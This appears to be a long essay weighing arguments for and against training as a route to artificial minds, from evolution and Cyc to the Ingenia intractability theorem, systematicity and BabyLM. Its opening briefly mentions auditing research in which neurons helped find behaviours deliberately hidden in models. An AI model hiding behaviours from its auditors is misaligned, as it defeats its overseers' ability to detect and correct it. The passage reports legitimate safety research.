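Nobody can vouch for a large network's behaviour on every input, but for very small networks this is possible. The makers of the clock network could test it on every question, and Katz and colleagues (2017) proved some safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Developers check language models for problems by testing samples, and knowledge of neurons can help. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that had been deliberately hidden in models. However, neurons were usually worse at spotting harmful text than a classifier trained on labelled examples. An auditor who finds nothing this way still can't rule out that a neuron with a known role does something new in an untested context.

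Explanation has improved the most. Skilled researchers can now describe what many individual neurons do in a sentence each, and with a few hours' work they can explain part of how a model answers some short prompts. AI agents do more and more of this, so it takes people less time. But researchers need the weights, which is why much of the work uses Qwen and Llama, models that anyone can download. If a model's weights are secret, only the company that made it and those it gives access can study its inner workings. Even they have no short account of how the whole network turns a question into an answer, and the descriptions of its neurons would fill many books.

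## The case for learning as a route to minds

People reasoned and planned for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was, so a program could be a mind even if nobody understands how it works. Those who think training can produce a mind cite evolution, knowledge that nobody can put into words, the history of AI research, and what it takes to predict text.

### Evolution as an existence proof

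The argument from evolution has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human minds, although the process involves no understanding.
2. It did so by search, and each person's own learning then did much of the remaining work.
3. People can run search and learning on computers.

It should follow that people can produce minds this way too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses earlier versions of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compared minds with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly.

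Evolution is good evidence that a mind doesn't need a designer who understands it. It doesn't show that people have enough computing power to make one by search, because evolution's search was enormous. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computing all the nervous systems in evolutionary history have done, counted in single operations such as an addition. It assumes that the average animal was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system it puts at 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would do 10²⁵ operations a second. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

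Shulman and Bostrom had estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to repeat a billion years of this in one year, depending on how much of each neuron's detail matters. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because they assume 10²⁵ neurons, at least one operation per neuron per second, and a speed a billion times faster than life, which makes 10³⁴. With that correction, a year's run would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, and Cotra's total is close to the bottom of that range.

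These figures leave out the animals' surroundings. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a thermodynamics-based estimate of 10⁴⁵ for simulating the whole Earth and another estimate of 10⁶⁰ for simulating it molecule by molecule.

Training AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations. By Cotra's figures, evolution performed more operations than that every second. A training run ten thousand times larger would match less than two minutes of evolution.

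The gap rules out rerunning evolution, but training does not have to be as wasteful as evolution was. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection keeps producing reliably lethal mutations and that much of selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. They thought an engineer might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computation, and saw no way to tell which. Cotra adds that if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Instead, it beat nearly all human players at StarCraft. This shows that evolution's total computation is a poor guide to how much a particular ability requires. StarCraft is only one game, though, so the result doesn't show that training is as efficient at producing general abilities.

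### Luck and the octopus

Evolution may also have produced us by luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that minds like ours evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, so we can't infer from our existence whether the problem is manageable or nearly impossible.

Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Our ancestors had to acquire such abilities for us to be here asking how easily intelligence evolves, but octopuses did not. However, no other living species has reached the human level, and the common ancestor already had neurons,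 which may have been the hard part to evolve.

The timing of evolution on Earth also gives some evidence of how much luck it needed. Suppose evolution had to get through several steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where it succeeded, the steps would be spread fairly evenly, and the time left at the end would be about as long as the time between consecutive steps. Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, which suggests a handful of very hard steps, not hundreds. The same model implies that at most one of these steps has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that luck weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it.

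### What animals know at birth

The second premise gives learning much of the credit, but the neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, thinks this is wrong for most animals. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador also notes that one system for answering questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to get that many.

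But the colt's ability to walk came from evolution, which is also a search. Zador's objection is therefore a reason to give more of the credit to search and less to learning, but the argument requires only that the two together can produce a mind. The objection does count against the view that a blank network could become a mind with a human childhood's worth of experience. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, and developers have since trained models using more operations than that. Even GPT-3, in 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes.

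The human genome is too small to store a finished mind. According to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), it has room for about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. So genes must contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules can produce a working network. They took a network of about 600,000 weights that reads handwritten digits and had a second network, 322 times smaller, generate its weights. Without further training, the generated network got 94% of digits right, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained one. With a generator 1,038 times smaller, it still got 79%. Starting from the generated weights did not help the network learn to recognise clothing, though the researchers found that this approach did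 help on more complex tasks.

A common view is that pretraining does for a network what evolution did for the brain. A vision researcher commenting on *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay enthusiastic about learning at scale, disagrees. The researcher argues that networks need so much more data than people because they lack people's innate structure, and that researchers should build much more of it in. That may well be more efficient. But needing more data only makes learning less efficient, and the argument from evolution is meant only to show that learning can lead to minds.

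### What people know but cannot state

Evolution shows that minds can arise without anyone writing them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to think that nobody could write one. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others, but they can't say how they do it.

If a written program contains only what its programmers can state and what follows from that, it will lack what they know but can't state, including most of how people see, speak and judge. A mind needs at least some of those abilities. A learning algorithm avoids this problem because people can supply examples of things they can't explain. They can label photographs of a friend without knowing what makes the face recognisable.

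Domingos writes that "no one knows how to program a car to drive". The claim is more plausible for recognising a cyclist in the rain than for stopping at a red light, and self-driving cars have long combined learned vision with hand-written rules.

Another of Polanyi's examples supports his critics. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he explained how cyclists stay upright. When they begin to fall to one side, they steer towards that side, and the slower they are going, the tighter they must turn. Few cyclists could state this rule, but Polanyi did, and engineers can write control programs based on it. So when people follow a rule without knowing it, somebody else may still be able to discover it and write it down. Linguists do much the same when they work out a language's grammar from what its speakers say.

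Recognising a face involves far more quantities than balancing a bicycle, which depends on only a few, such as lean, speed and steering angle. An image of a face has thousands of points, all of which change in brightness when the light changes or the head turns. People tried for decades to write rules for recognising faces and made some progress, but learned programs now do it far better. Polanyi's argument explains why writing such rules is so slow, though it doesn't prove that it can't be done.

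### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down what people know is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His team set out to state in formal logic, one at a time, the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that people who die stay dead. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough of these facts to read ordinary text and learn the rest on its own.

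In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. According to *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, it had about 30 million assertions after forty years, and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc had about 120 times as many entries as Lenat had planned, but it never became able to continue learning on its own.

*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) describes how Cyc, a system of hand-written rules, misread a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's rules stated that people have no electrical parts, but it inferred that "Fred while shaving" did have them, so it output a question about whether he was still a person. Programmers could easily add a rule about razors, but they could not foresee every such rule, because people rely on facts like this without being aware that they know them.

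Cyc had some practical successes. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into searches of patient records. But it never came close to the general understanding Lenat had hoped for.

Cyc's record shows that Lenat's estimate was wrong, but it is less clear evidence against writing minds in general, because a better design or a much larger team might succeed. Cyc was one project, committed to one kind of logic, and 200 million dollars over forty years is little compared with what companies now spend on training. Its makers also published few results on standard tests, so nobody can say exactly how far it got.

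The way Cyc fell short suggests that common sense is not a long but finite list. If it were, the gaps should have become rarer as the list grew, and Lenat's estimate should not have been off by a factor of a hundred. Language models trained on text also have no difficulty with Fred and his razor, although hardly anyone has ever written that a man is still a person while he shaves. This counts against Lenat's view that people had to enter common sense by hand because texts leave it out.

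Lenat came to see some value in both approaches. In 2023, the year he died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, which could check the models' reasoning and explain it step by step.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, made the most influential argument from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds progress back. Search and learning improve with more computing, which keeps getting cheaper, while hand-written knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it. Search and learning therefore eventually outperform it, and Sutton expects the same for anything else that minds can do.

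His four examples support him to different degrees.

| Field | What people had written in | What did better | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules for scoring positions | Networks that learn to score positions | The rules of chess and a search method |
| Go | Patterns and advice from strong players | Networks trained on the program's own games | The rules of Go and a search method |
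| Speech | Grammar and the sounds of words | Networks trained on recorded speech | A division of sound into pitches, based on human hearing |
| Vision | Detectors for edges and other features | Networks trained on photographs | A layout suited to images |

Sutton's account of chess is the weakest of his examples. He credits Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to massive search, but its designers had also put in everything useful they could find in chess books. Later developments in chess support his argument better. Stockfish, for years the strongest chess program, scored positions with hand-written rules. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020 and had removed the last of the hand-written scoring by 2024, because the program no longer needed it.

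Go is the clearest case of a program doing better without human knowledge. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor that learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the earlier version by 100 games to 0.

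Sutton describes a 1970s speech recognition competition, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of language. Harpy, the best-known system from that programme, combined the two approaches. It searched a large network of possible sentences, built from a grammar and pronunciations that people had written. Statistical methods then replaced hand-written knowledge over several decades.

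Computer vision changed suddenly in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The neural network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton was wrong 15.3% of the time, while the best rival, which relied on hand-designed features, was wrong 26.2%.

### Is an architecture built-in knowledge?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that machine learning still relied on human ingenuity, which now went into designing architectures instead of edge detectors. Convolutional networks work well on pictures because their designers knew that an object stays the same when it moves.

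Sutton concedes in his essay that vision networks build in convolution and some similar assumptions. He could add that the number of built-in assumptions has kept shrinking. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into small squares and fed them, much as if they were words, to a transformer, an architecture designed for translating languages. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images but better when trained on 300 million, so convolution had been a substitute for data, as Sutton would expect.

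An architecture that works for text, pictures and sound can't contain much knowledge about any one of them, but it does contain knowledge about learning, which someone had to discover. Rothschild similarly argues that one gradual, error-driven way of learning works across very different fields, but only as one component of architectures that include much more. Sutton's claim that computing is "the only thing that matters in the long run" is therefore too strong. His examples support the more modest rule that people should build in what helps a system learn and let the system learn the subject itself.

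All four examples are also single skills, and a mind needs many. The best evidence that the lesson carries over is that general systems now often beat specialised ones at the tasks the specialised ones were built for. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* observes that the usual way to solve a narrow language problem is now to take a model trained on broad data and adapt it slightly. The essay attributes the success of general models to the variety of their training data and cites controlled experiments. In one, small transformers learned to fit lines from examples. When trained on only a few kinds of problem, they treated every new problem as one they had already seen. Once the variety passed a certain threshold, they switched to a method that also worked on unfamiliar problems.

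Sutton does not think language models are the fulfilment of his lesson, and he has become one of their critics.

### What predicting text requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel to explain how training a language model on a task as modest as guessing the next token could produce a mind. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and announces the murderer's name. To predict that name well, a model has to have followed the plot.

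For perfect prediction, one can prove something close to this. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token, given everything so far, and q the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss is then

−Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible tokens. The first part is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. So a perfect predictor has to respond to anything in the earlier text that affects what comes next, including clues, arithmetic and the beliefs of characters.

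Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting text perfectly would take more ability than its writers had. The text may include a list of products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factorise the product, which is beyond any known method for large enough numbers. For the same reason, no real model will predict text perfectly.

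In practice, training lowers the loss only part of the way, and a model may never learn things that would lower it only slightly. Suppose the clues in a detective novel make it 90% likely that the butler did it and 10% likely that the gardener did. A model that uses the clues has an average loss of 0.33 when predicting the culprit's name, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives the two equal odds. But the name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so using the clues lowers the average loss over the whole book by less than 0.000004, far less than getting the punctuation right would.

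The argument can still hold despite this, because the same ability helps with many kinds of text. A model that can keep track of who knows what will do slightly better on novels, court reports, gossip and history, and these small gains add up. Whether the total is enough depends on the ability and on how long training lasts, and can only be determined by experiment.

Those experiments have given mixed results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board. They then trained a second network to classify each square as empty, black or white from the transformer's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed this activity to represent a different position, the transformer mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So it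 had learned something about the game from the lists and used it to predict moves.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found the opposite with directions for taxi journeys in New York. Their model nearly always gave a valid route, but the map its routes implied contained streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. The model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is a similar case.

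Prediction can therefore produce a model of what the text is about, but often only as good a model as predicting the training data requires. Text also contains mistakes, and a good predictor has to reproduce them where they are likely. Further training steers a model toward right answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for following the clues even when doing so would hardly have changed its prediction loss.

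### Scores in 2025 and 2026

All four arguments imply that learned programs should be able to acquire general abilities. Two recent benchmarks test this on problems chosen because existing models did badly on them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch now considers the test too easy to distinguish between the best models.

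The two figures are for different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after dealing with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. The problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, so a high score doesn't show that a model can decide which questions are worth asking.

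ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. It consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people, so a program can't do well by trying everything. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score when the test was released in March was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

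Rothschild quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. These results make that claim hard to maintain, because they show a network working out an unfamiliar game in a reasonable number of moves with its weights fixed. Nobody has written a program by hand that comes close to this across so many games.

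It is unclear how much of this ability belongs to the network. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the games to the model and returns its moves. The foundation uses the same harness for every company's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available during a long game. The weights were the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the software people had designed around the network. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

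Each game also ends within hours, and what the model learns in one doesn't change its weights for the next, whereas a person who starts a new job keeps learning it for years. Neither benchmark involves a body, so a perfect score on both would not refute Moravec's view that physical skills are much older than reasoning and harder to reproduce. Zador quoted that view in 2019 and wrote that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher.

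## The case that learning cannot reach a mind

Critics of learning differ in how much of it they reject. Some offer mathematical results about every possible learner. Others argue that people think, or acquire language, in ways that neural networks cannot match. A third group, including Sutton, believes in learning but thinks companies are training the wrong kind of system.

### Learning in every possible world

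The broadest result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. If every possible rule connecting inputs to answers is equally likely, then all learning algorithms do equally well, on average, on cases outside their training data.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the answer, 0 or 1, for five of the eight possible three-bit inputs. The other three answers can come out in eight ways, all equally likely whatever the first five were. Any prediction gets all three right in one of these ways, two right in three of them, one right in another three, and none right in the last. On average, it gets one and a half of the three right, the same as tossing a coin.

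Learning is useless here because of the assumption. In a world where it held, past sunrises would be no evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people could not learn anything either. Counting possible rules much as Seiller counted programs shows that nearly all of them have no pattern, but grammar, faces and falling stones do have patterns. So the theorem shows only that a learner, whether a brain or a network, needs an inductive bias that suits its world.

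In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) notes that a good model exists for any particular function a computer can compute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system with human-like general abilities.) He adds that whether learning from experience works is a fact about our universe, so anyone who denies that it works needs evidence about the universe.

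### A rule that gives no hints

Gradient descent cannot find some rules even though they follow a clear pattern. Suppose someone secretly picks some positions in a string of n bits. The answer for each string is 1 if the bits in those positions have an odd sum, and 0 if the sum is even. This is the parity problem, and there are 2ⁿ possible choices of positions.

Parity, the task of telling whether the bits at certain hidden positions in a string include an odd number of 1s, is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess about the positions is no better than a wild one. If the hidden positions are the first and third and a learner guesses the first and second, it will be right for exactly half of all strings, as it would be with any other wrong guess.

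Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Write the correct answer for a string x as h(x), using +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let f(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which that output changes with some weight. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient for that weight is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

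Only the second average depends on the hidden positions. For parities, the squares of this average over all 2ⁿ possible choices of positions add up to the average of g(x)², so the square for any one choice is typically about 1/2ⁿ of that total. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden positions is typically only 1/32,768 of the size of g. A learner would need about a billion examples to distinguish an effect this small from chance variation between batches. With 100 bits, it would need about 10³⁰.

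Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues found that, with 30 bits, gradient descent did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. A different learning algorithm solves the problem easily. It treats each example as an equation about which positions count, then solves the equations with school algebra adapted to odd and even numbers. This takes few more examples than there are bits. Parity therefore shows a limit of gradient descent, not of learning in general. It is also weak evidence about minds, because a person who looked at the examples without using algebra would not see the rule either.

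Intermediate steps in the training data remove most of the difficulty. Suppose the first, third and fourth positions count, and the data shows the parity of the counted bits so far after each of them. For 10110 these results are 1, 0 and 1. The first result always equals the first bit and matches every other bit only half the time, so the learner has n candidates to compare, one for each position. Each later result combines the previous one with one more bit, which again leaves at most n candidates. If 15 of 30 positions count, the learner has at most 450 candidates to compare instead of about a billion. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that networks can learn parity efficiently from this kind of data.

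People write down many such steps in worked sums, proofs and computer code, and a model that writes a chain of thought can produce its own. But nobody writes down the steps they use to recognise a face, and research often goes wrong for years before anyone knows which steps were useful. Where the steps are missing, reinforcement learning has to find them, and it can't start until some attempts succeed.

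### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows far faster than the complexity of the situations involved.

Their theorem takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer to whom they grant almost everything. Thinking is a form of computation, her data contains no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has a source D of pairs, each consisting of a situation s, written as a string of n bits, and a behaviour that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones that are human-like in situation s. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program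 A, no longer than some limit K, for which

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set. If people might do two of eight possible things in each situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She needs to find such a program only with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For situations of 1,000 bits, a margin of one in a million could be enough.

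The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Someone can draw samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true:

- An efficient program of size k or less gives every string its correct label.
- No program of size k or less is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

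For strings of 10,000 bits and c = 1/2, the margin in the second case is about 10⁻³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though the first has a perfect program and the second has none that beats a coin flip by more than this margin. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

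The proof then shows that solving Ingenia's problem would solve this one too:

1. Suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

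If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a reasonable probability of finding a program that beats chance, so enough runs will produce one. If no program beats chance, M cannot find one. Running M repeatedly would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which is impossible on the usual assumption, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems companies can make in the near future are "decoys", which seem human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. They apply the result to single abilities too, such as language or reasoning, because each can involve an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because anyone who could efficiently build the pieces and put them together could efficiently build the whole.

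### Whose behaviour the proof is about

Guerzhoy objects that D is a source of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. M has to work for all such sources, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does not rule out a method that learns from human behaviour but fails on the artificial sources, because step 3 could not use it. The proof does establish that some efficiently computable rules cannot be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have accepted since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

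Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would show that nobody can teach a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. ImageNet is an imperfect example because intractability concerns how effort grows with the size of the problem, and its photographs come in limited sizes. Guerzhoy's other example applies to images of any size: a program can easily learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet the proof would imply that this is intractable too.

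He compares the mistake to a well-known one about logic puzzles. No one knows an efficient way to solve every puzzle in which many true-or-false conditions must hold at once, but if each condition involves only two statements, an efficient method always works. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires examining its structure. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for example, mostly make legal moves. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only sources that a computer can sample efficiently, but Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little, because it still allows sources that produce ungrammatical nonsense.

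For the same reason, he rejects the claim that the real problem is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Her perfect data makes her task easier than an engineer's, but she has to handle any source of data, which makes it harder.

A defender could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including cryptographic scrambling methods, which nobody can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that the data could also include what people write on the paper or computer code for the algorithm, either of which might make it easy to learn. No learner can predict the result when somebody encrypts messages with a secret random key, but that is not an interesting fact about minds. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

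Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved learning from human behaviour to be intractable. But there is evidence that some efficient method exists. A child observes the people around her and within a few years behaves much as they do. Her brain must therefore use a method that can learn from human behaviour, although it would fail on many other kinds of data. Engineers may never find a comparable method, but a theorem that ruled out all such methods would contradict what children already do.

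Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a related argument from evolution. If no physical process can tractably produce beings that use language, then either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is wrong or we exist by an almost impossibly lucky accident. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption. This argument is weaker as a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not have.

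Existing models also seem to meet the theorem's low standard of beating chance. Almost no random string of 500 characters is something a person would write in reply to a question, so the chance level is close to zero. A language model's reply usually is something a person might write. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in trivially simple situations, but questions that fill several pages are hardly trivial. A defender of the theorem would have to argue that a real situation includes far more than any prompt, and that success on prompts will not carry over to real situations.

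### What the authors have written since

Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in their preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They write that machine learning will not provide a tractable account of general human abilities such as reasoning and planning. In the version published by a psychology journal in 2026, they are more cautious and deny only that there is good reason to expect such an account. They don't answer the objection there either. Guerzhoy's reply came out the same year in the journal that had published the theorem.

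In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may imitate people on well-defined tasks. They also compare the systems to tide tables, a comparison repeated in Radboud University's news item about their work. People could predict the tides long before they could explain them. The comparison is a fair warning to psychologists who want to use a language model as a theory of human thought. But a system could reason and plan very well without explaining how people do it, and it could have a mind unlike a human one, so this argument does not count against learning as a route to a mind.

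### Systematic thought

The best-known objection from the study of human thought is in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We should expect this if thoughts are made of parts and rules combine the parts. In a neural network, the two thoughts could be unrelated patterns of activity, and the network might have one without the other.

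Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if a network did turn out to be systematic, it would merely be carrying out a program of symbols and rules, much as a chip does, and the program would explain the thinking. That matters to psychologists who offer networks as a rival theory of thought, but it is no objection to growing a mind, because a training process that found such a program would have succeeded. Whether training produces systematic networks is a question for experiment.

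Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran such an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into action sequences such as WALK WALK. The networks got nearly all new commands right when the training set was a random sample. Then Lake and Baroni taught them "jump" only as a one-word command, together with many longer commands that used other verbs. A person who learns a new verb this way immediately understands "jump twice". The networks got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. They also did badly on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training.

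Five years later the same researchers reported a different result in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small made-up languages. For each language, the network saw a few examples, in which nonsense words such as "dax" stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them, and then had to give the meanings of new phrases. Because the meanings changed with each language, the network could do well only by learning to recombine words it had just seen. On a new language, it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right, and it made similar mistakes. The same method reduced errors on the "jump" commands to below 1%.

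The 2023 network used an ordinary architecture, so the 2018 failure came from the training, not from a limit on what networks can do. The network still got all the longer sequences wrong, and a critic can fairly say that Lake and Baroni trained it on systematicity itself. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues dealt with the longer sequences by having a language model break each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. Given 14 worked examples, the model got more than 99% of the long commands right.

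Training can therefore produce systematicity, though nothing guarantees it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why people are so reliably systematic still stands, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that networks will fall short. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which require models to combine newly discovered rules, make the broader claim even harder to defend.

Fodor later based another objection on the frame problem, which is how to work out which beliefs a new event affects. When an opponent leaves a chess game in anger, the other player may draw on anything from the rules of chess to last week's quarrel. As Guerzhoy notes, the problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. A mind would need only shortcuts that usually work, and learning is one way to acquire them.

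### How much children hear

Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text. By that estimate a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, which is some 270,000 times as many.

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children can learn a language from so little evidence because much of grammar is innate. English-speaking children learn to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" A simpler rule, moving the first "is" to the front, would give "Is the man who tall is happy?", and children hardly ever make that mistake. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of what adults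 say to young children. The networks learned the general patterns of the language well, but on questions like this one they tended to follow the simpler, wrong rule.

That supports Chomsky for this amount and kind of text. He has also made the stronger claim that language models can learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and so tell us nothing about language. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small models on English and on unnatural versions of it, such as English with the words shuffled or with a marker placed a fixed number of words after each verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against this claim and suggests that even a network with no built-in grammar has some useful bias.

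BabyLM limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. In its first year, 2023, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. These tests mainly cover grammar and simple comprehension, and no entrant could converse like a 13-year-old. The winners had also gone through their text hundreds of times, which no child does. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computing generally scored higher, so part of the gap between children and models exists because developers with plenty of text choose not to use it sparingly, having little reason to.

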